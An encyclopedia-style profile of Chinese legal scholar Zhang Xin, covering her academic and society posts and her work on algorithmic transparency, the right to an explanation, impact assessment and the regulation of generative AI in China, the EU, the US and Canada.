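# Zhang Xin (张欣): career and work on the law of algorithms and artificial intelligence

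## Education, university posts and public roles

Zhang Xin (张欣) is a Chinese legal scholar who studies how the law should govern algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI). She teaches at the School of Law of the University of International Business and Economics (UIBE, 对外经济贸易大学) in Beijing, where she was a full professor by April 2025 and Vice Dean by July 2026. Between 2019 and 2024 she published papers on the right to an explanation of an automated decision, algorithmic impact assessment (a structured review of the harm an algorithm may do), generative AI and algorithmic fairness. She holds an office in a national association for internet and information law and comments on AI policy in the Chinese press. Several other people share her name in Latin letters, including an economist at Beijing Normal University and a partner at the law firm Global Law Office (张昕).

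### Algorithmic governance and a refused loan

Algorithmic governance means the laws, standards and company practices that keep automated decisions transparent, fair and accountable. A decision is automated when a computer program assesses a person or decides something about them, as in credit, hiring and pricing. Firms like such programs because they can process very large sets of customer data. *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China* (2024), an article in a Singapore law journal, describes them as very promising for efficient service and new business, and traces concerns about them to the complexity of the models and problems with the data. Zhang puts transparency, fairness and accountability at the core of the whole system in the abstract of her 2023 paper on generative AI, *生成式人工智能的算法治理挑戰與治理型監管*.

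Suppose a bank uses a program to decide who gets a loan. The program calculates a score from the application form, the applicant's repayment history and perhaps some data from a shopping account, and rejects anyone who scores below the bank's cutoff. Rejected applicants are told only that they were refused.

Transparency concerns whether the applicant can find out that a program made the decision, which facts counted, and how heavily. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, the general data protection statute in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions that use personal information to be transparent. It also entitles people to ask for an explanation when a decision has a major effect on their rights and interests. A refused loan would often seem to qualify. But An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论* (roughly, "the layers of algorithmic transparency"), finds the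 article too general and abstract, and thinks it leaves some key questions open.

A program can be transparent in different ways. If a bank decides on a loan with a ten-line scorecard, anyone can redo the sum, but nobody can do that with a neural network that has millions of parameters. The bank then has to explain the result afterwards, for instance by working out which changes to the application would have led to approval. An calls these inherent and after-the-fact transparency. He also separates transparency centred on the model, which helps the bank's engineers see how it behaves across all applicants, from transparency centred on the user, which helps an applicant see what went wrong with one application. An values transparency partly as a tool for improving algorithms and proving things about them, but also for its own sake, because it keeps a check on the power of algorithms and protects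 human dignity. Someone who accepts this will want the bank to explain even a correct refusal.

Fairness concerns how the program treats this applicant compared with others. If the bank trained it on twenty years of its own lending, and its loan officers used to turn away people from certain districts, the program may well learn to do the same even though nobody wrote such a rule. A full explanation would show the applicant how the bank had wronged them, but it would not make the decision fair.

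Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation answers for the result. This is difficult because the bank may have bought the model from a software company, which may have trained it on data from somebody else. Unless the law settles which of them must correct the decision, compensate the applicant or face the regulator, each can blame the others. Chinese scholars also weigh the aims against each other. In *算法透明原则的迷思*, Shen Weiwei treats transparency as control in advance and accountability as control afterwards, and prefers accountability.

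### Posts at UIBE

No record has been found of where Zhang earned her law degrees, of any visiting posts, or of the year she joined UIBE. Her promotions are easier to trace, but they can be dated only to within a range of a year or more.

On 1 January 2024 Zhang was an associate professor, the rank just below full professor. Yang and Liu (2024) interviewed her for the state newspaper *China Daily* and gave her this title in their article, *AI revolution*. The School of Law confirmed the title by using its Chinese equivalent, 副教授, when it reposted the article on the university's news site.

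Zhang had become a professor by 28 April 2025, when the *Global Times* (环球时报), a newspaper of the *People's Daily* group, published her opinion piece *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* ("how to keep a firm hold on the initiative in AI governance") (Zhang, 2025). The author note describes her as a professor at UIBE's School of Law and a doctoral supervisor, which means the university allows her to take PhD students. The promotion therefore came in the sixteen months between the two articles. Her fairness paper, *算法公平的类型构建与制度实现* (Zhang, 2024), appeared during that period in the fourth issue of the law journal *中外法学* for 2024, but its record lists her school without her rank and so does not narrow the dates. The record also shows that she had a grant under Beijing's education research plan for 2021 to 2025.

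The same note in the *Global Times* also lists her as director of UIBE's digital economy and legal innovation research centre (数字经济与法律创新研究中心). The programme for a University of Hong Kong (HKU) conference in December 2023, the *Regulating Generative Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2023), lists the centre's director as Xu Ke (许可), then an associate professor of law at UIBE. Zhang therefore took over between December 2023 and April 2025, though someone else may have held the post between them.

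The centre's work is visible mainly through the people attached to it. Xu spoke in Hong Kong on content moderation, in a session about what AI companies must do under China's online content rules and how regulators oversee what the models produce. The centre also takes research fellows from outside the university. One in 2023 was Zhang Peng, a senior public policy expert at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, who had earlier worked in the treaty and law department of China's foreign ministry and joined government delegations negotiating international rules for cyberspace. Giving fellowships to company policy staff puts scholars in contact with the firms they write about, which is useful for anyone studying how algorithms work inside companies, but it also means the centre is not wholly independent of the industry. It is hard to tell from these two examples how far the contact or the lack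 of full independence has affected Zhang Xin's own work.

Her most recent listed title is Vice Dean of the School of Law, in the agenda for the *2026 Conference on Global AI Governance* (2026) of the China Law Society's Cyber and Information Law Society. Feng Hui was dean, and Gong Hongliu was also a vice dean. Zhang probably took up the post after April 2025, since her author's note in a newspaper that month doesn't mention it, but such notes are short and often omit administrative titles. The agenda doesn't mention the research centre, so it doesn't show whether she still ran it in 2026.

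### The Cyber and Information Law Society

Zhang's main position outside the university is in the Cyber and Information Law Society (网络与信息法学研究会), which hosted this conference. It is the China Law Society's research association for the law of the internet, data and, increasingly, AI. The China Law Society (中国法学会) is the official national organisation of China's legal scholars and practitioners, and it has research associations for other branches of law, such as civil law and intellectual property.

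Its officers include people from outside the universities. In July 2026 the president was Jiang Wei, who was also vice chairman of an advisory committee of the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court. Zhou Hanhua of Tongji University was executive vice president and secretary-general. The vice presidents included Wang Xixin, a professor at Peking University, and Diao Yunyun, who heads legal affairs at the technology company Tencent. In 2023 HKU introduced Chen Jihong, a partner at the law firm Zhong Lun, as one of the society's executive directors.

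Zhang is a deputy secretary-general of the Cyber and Information Law Society, working in its secretariat under Zhou Hanhua. At least three others share the title: Zhao Jingwu of Beihang University, Liu Jinrui of the China Law Society's own research institute, and Lan Lizhuan, who edits the journal *Digital Rule of Law*. Two more people, Zhou Hui and Zhang Jiyu, are executive deputy secretaries-general, which is normally a higher rank. The best evidence of what the deputies do is the society's plan for its own conference, in which Zhang, Lan and both executive deputies were each to chair a part of the day, while Zhao and Liu were to speak. The post seems to be a working one for people who help run the society's events. It is a sign of standing among her colleagues, but because at least four people hold it, it is a much smaller distinction than the English title might suggest.

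### The July 2026 conference

The conference was set for Saturday 25 July 2026 at UIBE, with the theme "Building a Global Compact for the Intelligent Age". The society was the host, and Zhang's law school organised it with UIBE's Institute for Foreign-Related Rule of Law. "Foreign-related rule of law" is China's official term for the law governing its dealings abroad. The details below come from the agenda the organisers issued beforehand, so they describe what was planned.

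The morning was to open with remarks from UIBE's Party secretary, from Jiang Wei and from Si Yanli, a deputy director of the Supreme People's Court's research office. Feng Hui would then preside over the launch of a large language model for foreign-related law, and Zhang would moderate the keynote speeches that followed.

She was to introduce eight speakers. Four were senior figures from Chinese institutions: Zhou Hanhua, Wang Xixin, Diao Yunyun and Yu Maoyu, the president of the People's Court Press. Of the other four, Rostam Neuwirth of the University of Macau planned to compare how the European Union and China regulate manipulation between humans and AI. Luca Belli of FGV Law School in Rio de Janeiro was to discuss Brazil's attempt to build "AI sovereignty" through regulation and industrial policy, and Benjamin Chen of the University of Hong Kong ethical decisions that people make through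 machines. Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center had no announced topic. The morning was to last two and a half hours, including the ceremony, so each speaker would have well under twenty minutes.

The afternoon was even fuller, with twenty-seven talks scheduled in one conference room over four hours, or less than nine minutes each. They were divided into three panels, on comparative law, on risk and general-purpose AI, and on standards and other soft law. Gu Lingyun of Peking University proposed governing AI agents according to how much autonomy they have. Zhu Yan, of an MIT project that catalogues AI risks, and Liem Guan, of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, were to speak jointly on how Western assumptions get in the way of understanding Chinese work on AI safety. Two of Zhang's younger colleagues at UIBE who also work in this field were on the list. Zhou Ruijue was to discuss who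 is liable when someone deliberately corrupts the data that an AI system learns from, and Li Haolin was to discuss using technical standards to regulate AI that imitates a person.

Zhang chaired the main session but did not give a talk. She was an obvious choice as vice dean of the organising school and an officer of the host society, so the role reflects her position more than the reception of her ideas. It still gave her an audience that few academics get in one morning, which included a senior judge's adviser, a Tencent executive and several of the foreign scholars who explain Chinese technology law to readers abroad.

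### Advisory work and public commentary

Chinese law professors often help draft the rules they study, and some of the people around Zhang have well-documented roles of this kind. According to his HKU biography, Xu Ke several times helped draft internet policies and regulations for the legislative affairs body of the National People's Congress and for the Cyberspace Administration, the main internet regulator. Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law whom Yang and Liu interviewed for the same article as Zhang Xin, was one of two Chinese experts on the United Nations' advisory panel on AI. No named source documents comparable work by Zhang Xin. She succeeded Xu in his post at the research centre, but that is not evidence that she shared in his drafting work. She also has the same surname as Zhang Linghan, so the two are easy to confuse.

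Her part in public debate is better documented. Her April 2025 commentary in the *Global Times* discusses a speech in which Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. Zhang defines each term. A safe system does not threaten individuals, society or the state, whether through its own defects or through attack or misuse. A reliable system runs steadily within its set functions and conditions, above all in critical fields. A controllable system leaves people in charge of its development, deployment and later changes, and lets them correct it or shut it down if it behaves in ways they did not intend.

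She then describes the tools China already has. Companies must file their algorithms with the authorities, and regulators keep track of services that generate or synthesise content. Rules and emergency responses vary with the level of risk, which in her view leaves room for firms to experiment and make mistakes. She next recommends combining "hard" law (binding statutes) with "soft" law (standards, guidelines and ethical codes). She also accuses certain Western countries of using technology blockades to hold back other countries' development.

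The piece is thinly argued. It gives no example of a harm that the filing system prevented, does not criticize existing rules, and claims that China's experience offers the world a ready set of institutional tools without supporting the claim. A short newspaper commentary on a leader's speech is hardly the place for any of that, so it would be unfair to judge her scholarship by it. The piece shows that a major state newspaper considered her suitable to explain official policy, but it is not evidence that she helped to make that policy.

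The op-ed's terms, safety, reliability and control, describe what a government or an engineer wants from a system, while the transparency, fairness and accountability central to her 2023 paper are mostly things a person can demand from whoever runs one. Algorithmic bias comes first in the op-ed's list of risks, which also includes privacy leaks, deepfakes and loss of control over the technology, but the op-ed does not mention the applicant who was refused a loan and might want to know why.

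## 2019 to 2022: the right to an explanation and impact assessments

### The black box in 2019

In 2019 Chinese lawyers often discussed algorithms as "black boxes" (算法黑箱), programs whose workings outsiders cannot see. Xu Feng (2019), in *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制* ("legal regulation of the AI black box"), used the example of robo-advisers, programs that recommend investments. Xu thought complete transparency impossible and treated disclosure as an exception to a general rule of secrecy. Under this approach, investors could still ask for a short account of the program's logic, assumptions, limits, risks, designers and major changes. Xu listed a right to an explanation and filing the algorithm with a regulator among the substitutes for full disclosure, and also wanted testing and third-party supervision.

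Zhang published two papers on the subject that year. *算法解释权与算法治理路径研究* ("the right to an explanation and paths of algorithmic governance") appeared in *中外法学*, the Peking University Law Journal. *从算法危机到算法信任* ("from algorithm crisis to algorithm trust") appeared in the journal of East China University of Political Science and Law, and Huang Weiwen (2025) lists it as one of three representative Chinese works on how law should regulate trust in algorithms. The first paper's title places the right within wider algorithmic governance, and the second's subtitle refers to "plural" solutions, so she evidently did not study the right as a remedy on its own. The record of the first paper is only bibliographic, so it doesn't show how she defined the right, who she thought should hold it or where she set its limits.

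### What a right to an explanation could cover

Much of the debate started from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. The regulation mentions a right to an explanation of an automated decision only in a recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the regulation therefore created no such right. Other scholars derived one from its requirement to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved".

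Wachter and her co-authors distinguished explanations of a system from explanations of a decision. A bank explains its system when it tells loan applicants that it scores income, repayment history and shopping data, and rejects anyone who scores below 600. It can do this before anyone applies. It explains a decision when it tells one applicant that they scored 570 and lost points mainly for two late payments. This second kind of explanation is far more useful to someone who wants to correct an error, but the bank can give it only after making the decision.

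The right's value depends on who can claim it as well as what it covers. The GDPR's main article on automated decisions applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a loan officer genuinely reviews each score, the article may not cover the applicant. Even under a broader right, the bank may claim trade secrecy or may be unable to usefully explain why a complex model produced a particular score.

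### Shen Weiwei's objection

Shen Weiwei's critique of transparency also came out at the end of 2019. It does not cite Zhang, so the two scholars were working in parallel. Shen defines transparency narrowly, as advance regulation that requires the designer or user of an algorithm to disclose elements such as its source code, input data and results. Shen argues that this is often infeasible, and often unnecessary even where feasible.

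Shen argues that disclosing algorithms is not always feasible because it can conflict with national security, social order and private rights. If an airport published the program that picks passengers for extra searches, terrorists could plan around it. Google once disclosed how PageRank ordered search results, but stopped after operators of spam and phishing sites used the information to raise their rankings. Lenders and medical firms hold personal data and trade secrets that they may have a duty or a right to protect. Shen allows exceptions, such as the software in voting machines, where all of these objections are weak.

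As for necessity, Shen argues that people can see an algorithm without understanding it. Judges and ordinary users can't read code. Engineers can, but they may not be able to predict how the parts of a large system will interact, and a model that keeps learning may have changed by the time they inspect it. The engineers who built AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could not explain each of its moves. Companies can also hide important information by releasing too much. Nor does disclosure reliably expose faults. The Heartbleed security flaw went unnoticed for two years in software whose code anyone could read. Publishing a breathalyser's algorithm also doesn't help if a police officer misuses the device.

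Shen's preferred alternative is accountability after the fact. The main example is file-sharing software in the United States, where courts came to care less about whether a network used a central server and more about whether its operator had contributed to copyright infringement. Shen thinks this approach is usually cheaper because establishing what happened is easier than predicting it.

This is persuasive on source code, but I don't think the file-sharing example applies well to lending. Accountability after the fact depends on somebody suspecting that something went wrong. A record company can find its songs on a network, but a refused applicant sees only their own refusal and can't tell whether the score was correct, mistaken or discriminatory.

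A right to an explanation provides one ground for suspicion, and much of Shen's critique does not apply to it. Shen classes explanation with audits and redress as tools that work after the fact. A bank can explain one refusal without publishing its code, so it reveals much less to fraudsters and competitors. The objection about understanding still applies, since the bank may give a neat explanation of a model that it does not understand itself. Telling the applicant which change would have led to approval partly addresses this, because an auditor can rerun the application with that change and check whether the result changes. Neither the explanation nor the rerun would reveal a pattern across thousands of applicants, because finding one requires access to the whole system.

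### Impact assessment and the Canadian questionnaire

Zhang discussed a tool of that kind, the algorithmic impact assessment, in *算法影响评估制度的构建机理与中国方案* ("how algorithmic impact assessment works, and a plan for China"), published in the second issue of the law journal *法商研究* for 2021. She treats algorithms as a "social power", discusses the purposes of assessment, compares the American and Canadian models and makes three recommendations for China. The record of the paper does not include the wording of those recommendations. The idea of social power fits the lending case well, because a bank or platform can decide who gets credit or work, much as an official might, but without the duty an official often has to hear people and give them reasons. She discussed impact assessment again in her 2024 fairness paper, as a check on discrimination.

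According to *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, an assessment is meant mainly to make the creator of a system consider possible harm before using it. The other main purpose is to produce documents that others can later use to hold the creator to account or to make policy. But the process relies on expertise and information that only the creator has.

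Karman Lucero's *美国算法治理政策与实施进路* describes a decentralised American system in which federal and state bodies, courts, companies and civil society groups each govern algorithms in their own fields. The United States therefore had no single model to copy. The best-known national proposal, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, would have had the Federal Trade Commission require large companies to assess high-risk systems, but Congress did not pass it. Canada adopted a narrower rule. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019, makes federal departments complete a standard questionnaire before they put a system into use, but it does not bind private banks.

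Suppose, then, that a Canadian federal department lends to small businesses and wants a scoring program like the bank's. Its staff answer questions about the project, the system, the algorithm, the type of decision, the likely effects and the data. Riskier answers earn more points. A second group of questions covers what the department has done to reduce the risk, such as consulting experts, testing the data for bias and giving applicants a way to appeal. The risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, determine the level:

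| Level | Score | Expected effects | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The program may |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The program may |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person must |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person must |

Suppose the program scores 110 of a possible 200 risk points (figures invented for the example). That is 55%, or Level III, so a person must make the final decision on each loan. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The score falls to 93.5, or just under 47%, which puts the program in Level II and allows it to refuse loans without direct human involvement. The department must still arrange an expert review and tell applicants that it uses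 automation. It must publish the assessment results at either level.

The deduction rewards useful measures that applicants would want, such as an appeal route and tests for bias. But a department with 79% of the mitigation points gets no deduction, while one with 80% may be able to take its loan officers out of the final decision. The department therefore has an obvious reason to claim the last few points, and it fills in the form itself. Publication helps because outsiders can at least challenge the answers.

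Wang Yuxiao, Wu Shaoqing and Zhang Jingyi, who work at a state research academy for information technology, describe related problems in China. In *算法影响评估制度的实践路径分析* (2024), they find that assessments in practice cover too broad a range of systems and use methods that are not transparent enough. They suggest sorting algorithms by a preliminary estimate of risk and concentrating on complex machine-learning systems. Assessors would then check the input data, the results, the safeguards, and how the company responds when people exercise their rights.

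### The 2021 statute and the 2022 rules

China's legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August 2021. Article 24 requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and forbids unreasonable differences in price or other terms of trade. Companies that use automated decisions for marketing must offer an option that does not rely on personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. The third paragraph gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that have a major effect on them, and a right to refuse those made solely by automated means. The word "solely" limits only the right to refuse. If a bank adds a loan officer to the process, a customer may lose that right, but on the plain wording the bank must still explain the decision if it reached it through an automated process.

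Articles 55 and 56 require an organisation to assess the effects in advance when it uses personal information for automated decisions, handles sensitive information or sends data abroad, among other cases. It must examine whether its purpose and methods are lawful, legitimate and necessary, how individuals could be affected, what the security risks are, and whether its safeguards are lawful, effective and proportionate to the risk. It must keep the report for at least three years. Unlike the Canadian directive, the two articles apply to private banks. But they set no scores or levels and impose no general duty to publish, so a refused applicant may never learn the results of the bank's assessment. They also apply only to the handling of personal information, so they do not cover an algorithm that does harm without using any.

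The statute therefore covers the subjects of both of Zhang's papers, but the dates give little evidence that she influenced it. The first public draft, of October 2020, already contained a right to an explanation and a duty to assess automated decisions in advance, and her paper on impact assessment came out months later. Her 2019 paper did precede the draft, but so did the GDPR, which has its own rules on automated decisions and impact assessments, and the work of Xu and others on the same tools.

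A week after the law passed, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, which Toner, Creemers and Webster (2021) translated for Stanford University's DigiChina project. The final rules, which took effect on 1 March 2022, apply to internet services that use algorithms to generate, push, rank, filter or dispatch. They cover news feeds, shopping sites and delivery platforms, but would rarely cover a bank's loan score. Providers must tell users that they use such algorithms and publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main workings. Users must be able to switch recommendations off or choose ones that ignore their personal characteristics. If an algorithm has a major effect on users' rights and interests, the provider must explain it and bear responsibility.

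The rules also require providers to review their algorithms regularly. Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people must file details with the authorities, including a self-assessment report. This filing requirement is closer to Xu's filing system than to the individual right in article 24, and it depends more on a service's political and social reach than on harm to a particular user. CSIS, a Washington research institute, published a commentary in favour of sorting algorithms instead by the type and severity of the harm they do.

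The off switch may do little by itself. Xu Ke and Cheng Hua (2022), in *算法悖论与制度因应*, drew on a large survey of Chinese users and found that people were strongly concerned about the risks of algorithms but behaved in ways that contradicted their worries. Convenience often competed with concern. They recommend moving from transparency towards "algorithm literacy" and building protections into how companies run their services. If they are right, a rule that relies on each user to act will fail to protect many of the people it is meant for.

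### How courts and scholars have read article 24

Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen (2024), who work at the Changning District People's Court in Shanghai, find in *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* that the third paragraph of article 24 is so vague that courts lack settled standards for reviewing an explanation. They propose a four-part test, which is not established case law. In the loan case, a court would first ask whether the refusal had a major effect on the applicant. It would then check whether the content of the bank's explanation was lawful, reasonable and within proper limits, and decide how much detail this kind of decision required. Finally, it would settle liability under ordinary civil law.

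Ben Zhaoqing (2024), in *算法解释权*, accepts that the paragraph creates a right to an explanation with Chinese characteristics, but thinks its structure remains unclear, and tries to work out who holds the right, when they can use it and what they should receive. Yang Jianxun (2026), in *算法解释权场景化配置的公私法区分与合作*, argues that who holds the right depends on whether the decision is public or private. Yang would let anyone whose basic rights suffer, even indirectly, from a government decision demand an explanation. Against a private company, a claimant would need both a specific legal relationship with the company and a major effect on their interests. For platforms, Yang keeps the private-law test for claimants but lets basic rights limit the platform's power. Under the private-law test, someone refused a loan would presumably have to show that applying for it creates such a relationship, because they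 never got a contract.

Scholars have disagreed more about the right to refuse automated decisions. Wang Yuan (2022), in *完全自动化决策拒绝权之正当性及其实现路径*, contrasts the Chinese right, which individuals must invoke themselves, with EU law, which generally prohibits fully automated decisions but allows exceptions. Wang reads the European requirement of a "human in the loop" as a duty on the organisation to intervene, which makes it clearer who is responsible. *智能行政中自动化决策拒绝权的证成与适用* (2025) calls the Chinese provision relatively crude and inflexible, but would still extend it to government decisions, through a compromise between a ban and a purely individual right.

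*On the Fair Analysis Obligation of Data Processor in Automated Decision-making* (Chen and Yan, 2022) cites Zhang's 2019 paper and, as its title indicates, concentrates on the organisation's duties. Zhang may have written on the right to refuse in 2021 and on algorithm audits about a year later, but no confirmed record of either paper has been found. An applicant rejected by a bank has to know that a program made the decision before they can object to it, so a duty on the bank has a practical advantage for them over a right to refuse.

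## 2023 to 2026: regulating generative AI and defining algorithmic fairness

### What large language models changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Zhang's paper on its consequences for algorithmic governance appeared in the May 2023 issue of *现代法学* (*Modern Law Science*). ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, which produces text, images, code or sound. In the abstract, Zhang names four technical traits of large language models: enormous scale, very many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), ease of extension and a very wide range of uses. She thinks these traits challenge transparency, fairness and accountability in every respect.

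The example of the refused loan suggests how the traits connect to the aims, though the abstract doesn't pair them. Suppose the bank replaces its scorecard with a language model that reads the whole application, recommends a decision and drafts the letter. Applicants who ask for reasons would quickly get a fluent explanation, but the explanation is also generated text, with no guarantee that it describes the calculation behind the refusal.

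Scale also makes unfairness harder to trace. The bank could at least search its own lending records for officers who turned away applicants from certain districts, but a language model learns from a huge body of text that the bank didn't choose and usually can't see. Because these models are easy to extend, more companies can be involved in a biased refusal and blame each other for it.

Some of these traits predate generative AI. Neural networks were opaque long before 2022, and banks already bought models from vendors. The range of uses is the most clearly new trait. A regulator could test a credit model on credit decisions alone, but a generative model may also answer complaints and screen job applicants, and a good result on one task is weak evidence about the others.

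### Governance-type regulation

Zhang sorts the existing approaches by what each government bases its rules on. The European Union regulates by risk. Its AI Act sorts systems into categories that include unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk (Yi Lei and Yang Zhong, 2026, *生成式人工智能数据安全风险评估的标准化研究*). China regulates by subject (主体), the person or organisation that bears the duties, such as the provider of a recommendation service. The United States regulates by application, so lending and hiring have separate rules. Zhang argues that all three approaches took shape in AI's "1.0 era" and fit general-purpose models poorly. It is hard to rank a model by risk before anyone knows its use, or to pick one responsible subject when several companies have shaped it.

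Other scholars divide the same countries differently from Zhang. *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管* (2025) describes the state's behaviour towards companies as that of a strict parent in the EU, a night watchman in the United States and a "companion" in both China and Britain. Sun Jin and Paziliya Yusufu (2026), in *全球人工智能治理的立法观察*, describe Chinese lawmaking as sorting AI by class and grade, which makes it sound closer to the European model than Zhang's contrast suggests.

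The approach she proposes instead, governance-type regulation (治理型监管), has three features: regulators share their power and coordinate with others, they combine several methods, and they keep their measures compatible. In the loan case, the internet and banking regulators might work with outside auditors, back a binding rule with technical tests, and accept one set of documents instead of three. These examples are illustrations, as the abstract names no institutions. It also leaves open who decides when the participants disagree, which matters because sharing power can weaken accountability. If the developer, the auditor and two regulators have all approved a model, each can blame the others if it fails.

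Jiang Xiaojuan, an economist and former senior official, later made a fuller case for sharing the work of regulation. *分布式AI治理* (2025) argues that regulators understand particular uses of AI much less well than the people involved in them, and that central rules take much longer to write than the technology takes to change. Jiang would therefore let groups with similar aims form their own communities of compliance, held together by technical safeguards, reputation and market pressure. The state would keep central control over AI that causes serious safety, ethical or value problems, which sets a limit on how far power is shared.

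### The Interim Measures and the European model rules

China's Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, before Zhang's paper came out. Within months of the paper, on 13 July, it and six other bodies issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which became China's main rules for generative AI. They took effect on 15 August. Li Yingli (2024), in *机遇与挑战*, calls them the world's first administrative rules specifically for generative AI to take effect.

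The Measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, providers must use lawful training data, protect personal information, prevent discriminatory or unlawful content, handle complaints and protect minors. Services covered by the older filing system for recommendation algorithms must also file under the Measures and, where applicable, pass a security assessment before launch.

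Seven bodies coordinated on the Measures, but the duties still fall mainly on the provider. In Zhang's terms, this is again subject-based regulation. The Measures also exclude uses that don't reach the public, so they would cover a bank's customer chatbot but probably not a language model the bank uses internally to score loans. A rejected loan applicant would have to rely on the older Personal Information Protection Law.

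This supports a rival view, that generative AI continues older algorithmic control and needs no wholly new framework. Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law holds a similar view. Her *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) describes the Measures as building on existing content controls and platform responsibility while adding new mechanisms. The Measures focus on the service and leave developers room to work on the underlying model. She thinks good governance may depend less on a "unified grand design" than on quick, narrow responses to problems that have already appeared, though she still expects a more comprehensive law eventually.

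The disagreement is largely about where a fault can be fixed. If a chatbot gives illegal investment advice, its operator can filter the output, and a service rule is enough. If the base model treats certain surnames as a sign of bad credit, many services may inherit the fault, and only the developer can remove it at the source. In China, many developers also run public chatbots and so fall under the Measures themselves, which makes this problem smaller. On the whole, the continuity view describes China's actions more accurately than Zhang's call for a complete change does. Her argument is stronger as a criticism of what the service rules leave out.

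The EU's experience also supports her argument only in part. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no separate regime for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add one. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. Zhang was right that ranking uses by risk would not be enough. But the EU kept its risk categories and added rules for models, so the old framework proved easier to extend than her "1.0" label implies.

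Chinese scholars have found more practical faults in the rules. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025) reports that authorities don't fully perform their filing duties and lack adequate supervision rules and supporting systems. It proposes that agencies share the information they collect, which is close to Zhang's demand for compatible measures. *论生成式人工智能的法律风险与治理路径* accepts the Measures as a basic framework but criticises some of their clauses, and would give developers more freedom to train on copyrighted and personal data. That might improve the models, but it would place some of the burden on authors and data subjects.

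### The value chain and workers in poorer countries

In the *China Daily* interview of 1 January 2024, Zhang told Yang and Liu that generative AI makes the old problems of privacy, data security and bias more complex and harder to detect and remedy. It also adds risks that appear only when people use it in new settings, including job losses, false information and "hallucinations", in which a model presents invented material as fact. In 2023, a New York lawyer got into trouble for filing legal research that ChatGPT had invented.

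Her law school says in its introduction to the interview that she proposed a governance framework fitted to AI's value chain, the series of companies and workers that turn data and computing power into a finished service. In the bank example, the base developer could document known weaknesses, the software firm could test its lending version, and the bank could answer to applicants and give them a way to appeal. Each would be responsible for what it can change. This division is weakest where the parts are combined, because a fault may appear only when a harmless model is given a badly written instruction. The applicant would still need one party to approach, presumably the bank, which could then recover its costs from the others.

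She also applied the value chain to inequality, saying that the most advanced applications and the industries that AI helps most are in rich countries, while people in developing countries could be among the first to lose their jobs and may gain nothing in return. For example, if a European retailer replaced its overseas call-centre staff with a chatbot, the retailer would save the wages and an American developer would collect the fee.

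She cited "research" for this but named none in the article. The same month, the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies but only 26% in low-income countries, because fewer people there do office work. It also found poorer countries less ready to benefit. The job estimates count against her claim about who loses jobs first, except in outsourced office work, while the finding on readiness supports her claim about who gains.

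### Three forecasts and the unfinished AI law

Zhang expected global AI governance to move toward more binding law, the use of AI to regulate AI, and a more inclusive international order in which China would play a large part. She saw governments as competing to write the rules, because a country with persuasive rules gains influence abroad. Her example was the "Brussels effect", in which companies elsewhere follow EU rules because following one standard is cheaper than following several.

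More binding law did arrive, though the forecast was fairly safe, since EU negotiators had agreed on their AI Act a few weeks before the interview. The Act entered into force in August 2024. China required labels on AI-generated content from September 2025, introduced national rules for AI ethics reviews in March 2026 and regulated AI companions from July 2026, according to Legal 500. In the United States, Liu Zhong and Li Weimin (2026), in *2026全球AI立法大变局*, count 150 state AI laws that took effect in 2025, although the White House opposed creating a new federal AI regulator.

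China still had no national AI statute in November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). In its legislative plan published that May, the State Council said it would speed up comprehensive legislation for AI's "healthy development", as quoted in Chen Lei's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). The National People's Congress Standing Committee, which would review the bill, showed less urgency in its own plan that month, listing the bill only among projects for research and drafting, to be taken up as circumstances allow. On 31 July, China's planning agency promised to speed up work on the legislation, in an announcement carried by IT之家 (2026), and its officials discussed it again on 3 November.

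Without an official draft, scholars have written their own. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities, while one at China University of Political Science and Law proposes rules based on risk and a fuller system of liability. Local legislatures are also experimenting, and *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the magazine *Liaowang*, presents their work as a trial for national safety rules. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in a Hong Kong journal, warns, however, that a law organised around a list of risks would treat AI as uniform and ignore differences in ability and setting. Zhang makes a similar complaint about the older frameworks.

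Using AI to regulate AI has produced more proposals than results. Wang Zhaoyu (2023), in *生成式人工智能视阈下算法审计的制度构建与路径创新*, wanted to "audit algorithms with algorithms", combining technical tests with a review of a company's paperwork. Two years later, *生成式人工智能的智慧监管* (2025) was still comparing models of "smart regulation". China's labelling rules require platforms to check for hidden identifiers in a file's metadata, which software can do at scale, but this is a much simpler task than having an AI system judge whether another one discriminates. Companies commonly use models to filter other models' output, so the prediction holds better for them than for regulators.

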